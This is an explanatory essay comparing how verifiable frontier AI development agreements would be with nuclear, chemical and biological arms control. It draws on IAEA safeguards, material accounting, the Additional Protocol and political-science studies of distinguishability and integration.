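# Verifiability of frontier AI development compared with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

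## What does it mean to verify an agreement?

Verification, in arms control, is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. States have wanted it since the start of the nuclear age. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly asked for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means" against violations (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Verification has since developed very unevenly. Inspectors measure civilian uranium and plutonium across the world and visit chemical plants, but no treaty body inspects biological laboratories. In recent years researchers have begun to ask how well an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the computing that produces them) could be verified in comparison. Whether states ought to sign one is a separate question, because how easily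 a rule can be checked doesn't determine whether it is a good rule.

The comparison draws on three treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party never to acquire nuclear weapons. Those parties must accept safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities.

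The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Members report relevant facilities and accept routine inspections there. They may also request a short-notice challenge inspection of a site they suspect.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors or inspections.

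### Monitoring and judgment

Arms control professionals separate monitoring from judging compliance, which everyday speech conflates. Edward Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* defines monitoring as gathering data that bear on an obligation. Governments then judge, at the political level, whether those data amount to a breach. Inspectors in the field therefore report an "ambiguity" rather than a "violation", partly because identifying a violation may require information that no single site visit can supply.

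The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the process from treaty text to response. The treaty defines which forces and activities comply. Satellites, sensors and inspectors collect data, and analysts then discard what is irrelevant, compare sources and assemble a picture that will still have gaps. Political leaders decide whether the picture shows compliance. If they think it does not, they choose between complaining quietly, changing their own forces and leaving the treaty. The United States divides the work in a similar way when a new treaty goes to the Senate. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the Secretary of State signs the assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies write a separate one on monitoring.

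If an obligation is badly worded, even good monitoring cannot verify compliance with it. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia each agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, but they never agreed on which warheads counted as deployed strategic warheads. Each side declared a figure based on what it chose to count, and neither could confirm the other's figure, even though inspections under an earlier treaty, START, were still running. The limit also applied only on the final date, so neither side could violate it before then.

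An AI agreement would face a similar difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier might establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, or that the model scored below a given mark on a test of dangerous abilities. Verification cannot establish whether either fact makes the model safe.

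### Correct and complete

Most verification starts from a declaration, a state's own account of what it has and where. A declaration can be incorrect, because an entry is wrong, or incomplete, because something is missing. An inspector can test correctness by weighing every container in a declared store, but this does not show whether the state has a second store that it never declared.

In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) claimed the right and the obligation to check both correctness and completeness. Checking correctness gives assurance that nobody has diverted material from declared activities to weapons, and checking completeness gives assurance that no undeclared nuclear activities exist. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) adds a case that falls between the two, the secret use of a facility that inspectors already know about. In its example, an operator puts undeclared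 uranium into a safeguarded reactor, lets the reactor turn some of it into plutonium, and then removes it. The state is then making material for a bomb even though the reactor is declared and all the declared fuel is present.

This distinction applies to AI almost unchanged. Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking that declared uses of computing are what their owners claim, checking that all work in known data centers is accounted for, and checking that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. A secret training run on declared machines would correspond to the uranium in the reactor.

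Of the two, completeness is much harder to establish. Until 1991, safeguards in practice focused on declared material in declared facilities. After the Gulf War, Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light. According to *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, an account by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), major parts of the programme were well away from declared sites and had no obvious connection to them, so traditional safeguards would probably never have found them. Iraq had also done undeclared work at declared sites, close to where the inspectors were working.

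South Africa had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted the world to believe that nothing remained. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the IAEA received "any time, anywhere" access to reconstruct the programme's history. An article in the IAEA Bulletin concludes that nobody can effectively verify the completeness of a state's declaration unless that state cooperates to a high degree, though a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

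Some doubt about compliance remains even when a state cooperates fully, because inspectors may have visited the wrong site, visited the right site in the wrong month, or interviewed the wrong people. Ifft concludes that an international body may know enough to say that a state is in breach but should be careful about certifying that a state is in compliance. He also warns that taking this principle to extremes would make it impossible to settle any compliance dispute. The IAEA therefore offers "credible" assurance and says that it cannot offer absolute assurance.

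### Where the evidence comes from

Verifiers use declarations, inspections and national technical means. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses to watch another state without that state's help.

The United States and the Soviet Union began with national technical means, because they already ran those systems and needed no one's permission to use them. What they could detect from outside then influenced what they were willing to ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which distant sensors could detect. It did not ban underground tests, in part because the two governments could not agree on how many on-site inspections such a ban would need. The missile agreements of 1972 also relied on national technical means alone, and the parties promised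 not to hide weapons from each other's satellites. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required bombers that carried nuclear cruise missiles to look different from bombers that did not, so that the other side could tell them apart.

Inspectors first entered missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Routine inspections check a host's declaration at the sites it lists, and short notice makes it harder for the host to stage what inspectors will find. Challenge inspections go to places where nothing relevant is supposed to exist. Both kinds expose the host to some risk of espionage, so negotiators have adopted managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets irrelevant to compliance. Under the IAEA's version, the host may protect commercial and other sensitive information, but inspectors must still be able to establish that no undeclared nuclear activity is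 happening there.

Declarations are useful, even though they come from the state being checked, because they give inspectors specific claims to test. Once a state has put a number and an address on record, a single contrary finding is evidence of a false statement, and the state can no longer say that it was not asked. The great majority of the information the IAEA uses comes from states themselves and from the agency's own verification work, and the rest comes from open sources and third-party tips.

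No single kind of evidence is enough to verify an agreement, and Mayhew and colleagues write that arms control has found no "golden key". In a working system, a satellite might photograph an unlisted building, an inspection team might ask to enter it, and analysts would compare what the team saw with what the state had declared. These steps are hard to connect because an international inspectorate depends largely on governments for intelligence, and governments dislike revealing how they obtained it. Ifft suggests that governments could point inspectors to a suspicious site without explaining why, though such a tip carries less weight than an open accusation backed by evidence.

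### Which violations matter, and how soon

The Congressional Research Service states that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s, the United States adopted the standard that a treaty was adequately verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and cancel out the advantage. Officials in the Reagan administration thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union might also embarrass the United States by getting away with small breaches that brought no military gain. They demanded "effective" verification, which covered those breaches as well. In practice the two standards were very similar. The veteran negotiator Paul Nitze, defending the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a meaningful banned force for long without giving some sign of it.

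The standard has two parts, an amount and a time. The amount depends on how much a cheater would gain. A country gains far more from its first bomb than a country with over a thousand warheads gains from ten more. The IAEA therefore plans around a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, and a detection time, its estimate of how long it has to notice a step toward making one. Verification that meets such a standard also deters cheating, because a government that expects to be caught before it benefits has less reason to start.

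Nobody has settled either number for AI. A very large training run may last months, which gives monitors time to notice it. But the finished model is a computer file, which its owner can copy in far less time than inspectors need to reach the site. Detection "in time to respond" may therefore have to mean detection before training ends.

### How a frontier AI model is made and used

Production starts with hardware. A few companies design specialised AI chips, and developers install thousands of them in data centers and link them with fast cables so that they can work on one problem together. This stage leaves the most obvious traces: factory and sales records, large buildings, cooling equipment and connections to the electricity grid.

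Training turns the hardware into a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training means showing it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights, over and over, so that its predictions improve. The usual measure of the effort is compute, and for a training run the unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A run's total is roughly

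total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of running.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s. At up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

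A rule on training can use this arithmetic by setting a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A high threshold helps a verifier because a run above it occupies many machines for a long time, and so leaves a sustained draw of power, heavy traffic between chips, logs, and saved copies of the partly trained model. Baker and colleagues limit their study to this scale, which they put at thousands of chips for multiple months. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes, however, that a threshold would ideally change as better algorithms allow developers to reach risky capabilities with less compute.

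After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example to follow instructions or to specialise in writing software. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original run, and someone who already has the weights may need only a handful of chips. It leaves behind only some training data, a log and an altered copy of the weights, and a short job on a few machines is hard to distinguish from a data center's ordinary load.

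Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer, a program or a sequence of actions on a computer. One request takes very little computing power, but millions of users can keep whole data centers busy. Inference often uses the same chips as training. An outside observer can measure power use and network traffic, but can't tell from them whether the model is helping a student with homework or planning a cyberattack. The inputs and outputs would show this, but they are often private.

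At each of these steps, researchers also look for algorithms that reach the same capability with less compute, usually through experiments much smaller than a full training run. The results are code, papers and internal notes, and some are short enough to fit on a page or for an employee to remember and take to a new job.

These traces become fainter from the first step to the last, from buildings and power lines to ideas. What the three treaties try to control varies in a similar way. Nuclear safeguards track a material that inspectors can measure. The chemical convention's inspectors deal with toxic substances and the plants that can make them. The biological convention bans a purpose, and the means of pursuing it are so ordinary that, according to Ifft, the capability to make such weapons exists in "any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry".

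Baker compared AI only with nuclear arms control and considered only training on large numbers of specialised chips. He concluded that, after substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be similar in scale to those that nuclear arms control has managed before. Chips, like nuclear material, are physical things that someone can count. It is less obvious what a fine-tuned copy of a model or a better algorithm resembles. It is also unclear which steps in AI development are like plutonium, which are like a chemical plant, and which are like a laboratory culture of bacteria that may have a legitimate purpose.

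## What makes a technology easy or hard to verify?

An AI chip's similarity to plutonium or a bacterial culture matters only if it affects what inspectors can find out and what sensitive information their visits expose. Political scientists have studied past negotiations to look for the properties that have these effects.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though an agreement that left their relative power unchanged would save both sides money. They argue that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, which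 Coe and Vaynman consider incomplete because a state could end the secrecy by granting inspectors full access.

They set this out in a model with two states, one that could arm and one that watches it. In each period, secret arming has a chance λ of succeeding, at which point everyone knows about it. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring has a chance τ of catching it. The first state has no reason to cheat as long as

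δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, and it comes from the costs of arming and conflict that both sides avoid. G is what a newly armed state gains compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of trying to arm, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater expects to lose, and the right side is the net benefit it expects from cheating.

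To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose S is 10, k is 2, λ is 10% and δ is close to 1. If G is 60, monitoring has to catch about a third of attempts in each period. If G is 80, it has to catch about 56%. The required level of monitoring therefore rises with the size of the prize, and it also rises when a state can arm faster.

Too much monitoring can also undermine an agreement. The more a state learns about its rival, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Inspections can support an agreement only if deterring cheating takes less monitoring than would make the inspected state unsafe. When satellites and spies already provide enough information, states can sign without any inspections. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible,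 however tempting it was to cheat.

The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman note that a few false alarms would change little, but more of them would make a deal harder to sustain, because the watching state may punish a state that has complied.

Iraq is the most severe case of the trade-off. After the Gulf War, the United States demanded proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction while supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq's Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding the weapons programmes and for protecting Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to such places, which senior American officials took as a sign of hidden weapons. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the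 danger that inspections posed to the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, which is much harder to establish.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft factories could quickly switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could enlarge an army just as fast, so limits on either would have required inspections. The Allies had inspected defeated Germany with some success, but Britain refused to be inspected itself. Inspectors would have discovered how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

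Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off. While negotiating the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman add that a trusted third party could inspect on a rival's behalf and report only whether the inspected state was complying. This works only if that state believes its rival has no agents among the inspectors, and the CIA reportedly had agents among the inspectors in Iraq.

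The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what is being limited. Inspections have to be more intrusive if it is small, can be made quickly or at many sites, or resembles something civilian. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, inspectors would visit a modest number of large plants that work slowly. If production were allowed and only turning the material into weapons were banned, they would have to search many military bases for a small activity that looks like testing ordinary explosives. The severity also depends on what else is at the site, since a civilian company's plant in a country with a free press holds fewer military secrets than an army factory in a closed country.

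### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) turn these observations into two measures that can apply to any technology. They point out that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling something "dual use" does little to show whether states can control it.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they are made or deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a verifier needs more information.

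Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, which depends partly on how cheap it is. When integration is high, an inspector learns more that is unrelated to the agreement, because other weapons may rely on the same technology and the same building may hold other secrets.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Few obstacles: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Inspections are necessary and tolerable: nuclear and chemical technology |
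| High integration | Inspections are risky but less necessary: warships, military aircraft, artillery | Inspections are both necessary and risky: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 |

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its spacecraft. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres, while missiles sat in underground silos. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspections. Two explanations for this success could both be true. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe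 reply that the rockets themselves had changed, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that describes physical differences between missiles and space rockets.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. An American official said in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but could not usually establish what went on inside. States still accepted inspectors, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the technology's low integration, since a visit to a reactor reveals little about an army or an air force. West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but it complained only about nuclear industry secrets.

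Warships and combat aircraft present the reverse problem. They are easy to recognise but so common in armed forces that inspecting them reveals a great deal. States have either relied on their own intelligence, as with the battleships, or restricted where and when inspectors could go. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed restricted on-site inspections of tanks and combat aircraft, which are mobile and fairly easy to hide.

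Anti-satellite weapons combined both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In talks in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The United States insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but could not devise a way for the Soviets to check. By then both countries also relied on satellites for intelligence, navigation and targeting, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks failed, the last between 1987 and 1989. Yet the two governments agreed in 1987 to inspect each other's missile sites, so hostility alone can't explain the failure.

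To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, which produced 29 episodes. For each episode, they wrote a case study, rated distinguishability and integration as high or low, and compared the expected obstacles with what negotiators discussed and signed. They judged that 23 episodes supported the theory strongly, one supported it moderately, five were neutral and none counted against it.

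That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers rated the technologies and judged the outcomes. Only five of the episodes fall in the worst combination, where they place AI, and one of those is motor vehicles, for which they list no attempt at an agreement. The two studies are also not independent, since Vaynman is an author of both.

Distinguishability and integration also cannot by themselves explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings. Military uses of both are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and both are little integrated in armed forces but highly integrated in the civilian economy. Yet they judge inspections tolerable for chemical technology and intolerable for biotechnology since 1953.

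They expect AI controls to face "insurmountable challenges". In their view, any sign of a military purpose will be hidden in the code, and AI will spread through so many weapons and products that states will refuse to disclose their algorithms. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

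This is a forecast, because the study did not test AI or the hardware behind it. In an appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but they leave both out of the test because neither is itself a weapon. They add that no government had seriously considered limiting such technologies, so counting the absence of agreements as evidence would have biased the test in the theory's favor.

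The forecast also concerns limits on military AI. A cap on all training above a certain size would apply to civilian and military developers alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the interwar years, when the powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles instead of trying to separate military ones from civilian ones. The cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. A broad cap on AI training would also impose civilian costs, and it would not reduce integration, since inspectors would still be entering data centers that hold other people's secrets.

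### What negotiators have accepted

Verification can also be studied by counting what treaties contain. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The team worked at a two-day event in April 2026, where the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University gave about 60 arms control specialists and students access to its database of agreements. The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2. Automatic triggers for inspections and the number of stages in a weapon's life that verification covers each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

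Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed with 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36.47, more than the average for high-risk weapons.

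Wan and colleagues conclude that political symmetry explains the top scores better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand from the other what it had to accept itself. The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly because it limited only Iran's programme. Coe and Vaynman explain that deal differently. In their account, Iran accepted close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants because these were not military sites, and the agreement left out the bases where inspectors might have identified targets.

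The score measures what negotiators wrote down, not what verification could have achieved. A low score may mean that a technology is hard to inspect, that the parties did not want inspectors, or that they did not need any. The interwar naval treaties, for example, had no inspection provisions, but the parties could still check compliance. The weights used in the score are also a matter of judgment, and the team's online tool lets users change them and see how the rankings change. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the design of verification matters.

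*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an international institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. A hundred states would struggle to coordinate inspections of each other, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, eight to nine times as often. But every clause that forbade interference with national technical means was in a bilateral treaty.

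Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new multilateral inspectorate for AI, but they identify three ways the analogy with arms control fails. The first is dual use. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing for a substance. Enrichment plants are also dual-use, so this contrast doesn't hold for all arms control, but inspectors can at least measure enriched uranium. The second is staffing, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The third is speed. The inspection procedures adopted in 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and inspection procedures for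 AI would have to change with them.

### Six tests

An older standard is that verification should catch a significant violation in time to respond. Together with these studies, it suggests six tests of how verifiable an activity is.

1. Scarce physical input: does the activity depend on a material or machine that has few sources and that someone can count?
2. Visible signature: can satellites, spies or public records reveal it without the host's help, as they revealed battleships under construction?
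3. A stable quantity that matters: is there an amount below which cheating brings little advantage, and will that amount still be right in several years?
4. Distinguishability: can an inspector tell the prohibited use from the permitted one, and how quickly could the owner switch between them?
5. Integration: what else would an inspector learn on the way to an answer, and how much would the host lose if a rival knew it?
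6. Time from violation to harm: how long does a cheater need before the violation pays off, and is that longer than others need to notice and respond?

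## How are nuclear agreements verified, and how often has cheating been missed?

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are rare, radioactive and slow to make. Baker writes that acquiring this material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and that design and assembly are relatively simple. IAEA inspectors therefore track the material in states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia already had thousands of weapons when they began to limit them, so they counted missiles, bombers and warheads instead.

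A civilian nuclear industry can supply both highly enriched uranium and plutonium for bombs. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs split to release energy, and enrichment plants raise that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched when the share reaches 20%, and a bomb typically uses about 90%. Inside a reactor, some of the other uranium turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel.

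### Declaring and measuring the material

An NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state reports every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, uranium mills and certain waste sites, and gives the IAEA each facility's design. Inspectors compare the design with the building during and after construction, partly to make sure that the layout does not make violations easy to hide.

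The IAEA divides a nuclear facility into material balance areas. For each area, the operator records the opening stock of nuclear material and everything that enters or leaves. The operator also has to record changes to the material inside the area, because a reactor makes new plutonium and some isotopes decay in storage. The state sends these accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors check them on site.

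Much of the checking is simple. Inspectors count containers, read serial numbers and weigh cans. They also use gamma-ray and neutron detectors to find out what a sealed container holds. Spent fuel stored under water gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors look for through a special viewer to tell real fuel from dummies. For the most exact results, they send small samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they combine quick checks of many items with precise measurements of a few. In a store of 500 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, an operator who wants to divert 8 kg could empty four cans or take a tenth of the contents of 40. Inspectors can recognise an empty can quickly, but with only four in the store they would have to check about 220 cans at random to have a 90% chance of finding one. A can with a tenth missing looks normal and has to be measured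 precisely, but with 40 of them in the store, inspectors would need to measure only about 28 cans for the same chance. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive material.

Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat measurements. After measuring a container, inspectors close it with a seal that shows tampering and is hard to counterfeit, or leave a camera recording the room. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nobody near the container, the earlier measurement still holds. The IAEA also installs instruments that count and measure material automatically, especially in areas too radioactive for people.

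The timetable depends on how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. The IAEA publishes a significant quantity for each material and an estimate of the time needed to convert it into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
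| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in other unirradiated forms, such as oxides | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These estimates are cautious, because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The IAEA's timeliness goal is to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity before the state could finish a weapon. Baker gives the usual inspection intervals as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even the shortest interval exceeds the conversion time for metal, so routine visits alone might come too late. The IAEA therefore adds inspections at random times. Critics say the intervals predate modern enrichment plants, which work much faster than older ones. Some also think the significant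 quantities are two to eight times too high.

### The material balance and its limits

At the end of each accounting period, usually a year, the operator measures the closing stock and inspectors verify it. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Receipts" here covers every increase in nuclear material, including plutonium made in a reactor, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including decay and measured waste. If a facility handles only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means something is missing or someone has made a mistake. If it handles powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to pipes and tanks.

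This error is small as a percentage but can be large in kilograms. The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant to close its balance with an uncertainty of 1% (one standard deviation). A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year therefore has an uncertainty of 80 kg. Even if nobody takes anything, MUF will differ from zero by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, the alarm threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would cross it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.3 standard deviations, or about 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. If the operator took just one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would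 rise from 5% to about 6%.

The difficulty is the size of the plant. With the same 1% error, inspectors could detect the loss of a single significant quantity at a plant that handled 240 kg a year. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of only 0.2% at enrichment plants. For a plant that took in 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 7 tonnes of uranium-235, that would be an uncertainty of 14 kg. Inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 46 kg there, well below the significant quantity of 75 kg. The expected uncertainties are based on operating experience from the 1970s, so a modern plant may do better than 1%. But the error would have to fall to about 0.03% before the annual balance at the 8-tonne plant could reveal a loss of 8 kg.

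Closing the balance more often helps inspectors detect sudden theft. The same plant handles about 670 kg in a month, so with an error of 1%, inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg. In practice the result would be less exact, because a running plant has material in its pipes and tanks that is hard to measure. Monthly balances are less effective at detecting an operator who takes 700 grams a month. Adding up the results over a year cancels out some random errors but not systematic ones, such as a scale that always reads slightly high.

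The IAEA calls hiding a theft within this uncertainty "diversion into MUF", and its glossary lists other ways to conceal a theft. An operator can falsify records, for example by overstating how much plutonium went into waste. It can also replace stolen fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another facility for an inspection.

Inspectors therefore compare the accounts with evidence that doesn't depend on the balance. A reactor's power output limits how much plutonium its fuel can contain, and one plant's shipping records should match what is measured on arrival at the next. At some plants, operators must declare certain deliveries on arrival and hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. Even if an operator can hide the loss of 8 kg in the measurement error, cameras and radiation detectors can show the material leaving the building by a route that should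 not be in use.

If the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it asks the state for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. It can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify compliance, even without proof that material went to weapons. But Baker finds that it has reported states only when there was fairly clear evidence of serious violations. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone, so the consequences depend on governments, especially the great powers. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million, which is small by military standards.

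### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

These checks cover only material that a state has declared, so they did not expose Iraq's secret facilities. After the international reaction to its invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's government also decided to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor for a bomb, which would have tested the accounting system directly. It dropped the plan only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

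Safeguards agreements had largely left the detection of secret facilities to others. Experts whom Baker cites say that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find such facilities and thought that few states could build a complete nuclear industry in secret, though he notes that these experts give little evidence for their explanations. The IAEA already had the formal power to request a special inspection anywhere, but it rarely did so because governments thought this appropriate only when there was already credible evidence of a violation.

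In 1993, the IAEA began a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could adopt some of the new measures under its existing powers but needed new legal authority from each state for the rest. In 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that add to a state's existing safeguards.

A state that accepts the Protocol declares much more of its nuclear industry, including its mines and mills, all the buildings on a nuclear site, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they may need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there.

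Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, usually by wiping a cloth over surfaces. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that are hard to clean away, and a laboratory can analyse them to tell whether someone has handled enriched uranium. But the state may say it cannot provide access to a place outside its declared sites, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA another way, such as at a neighbouring location.

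The Protocol is voluntary. More than half of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states have adopted it, including most of those with large nuclear industries, but many have not. Without it, the IAEA does not claim that a state has no undeclared facilities. Even with it, the IAEA can take years to reach that conclusion. In 2021, it was still evaluating the question for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

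Inspectors with more access also still need to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers that the Security Council gave it after the Gulf War. He found no case in which the IAEA's ordinary procedures had been the main source of the lead.

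The IAEA learned of Iran's first secret sites from outside sources, though accounts differ on who exposed them. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers, which is the common view. Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had informed the IAEA first.

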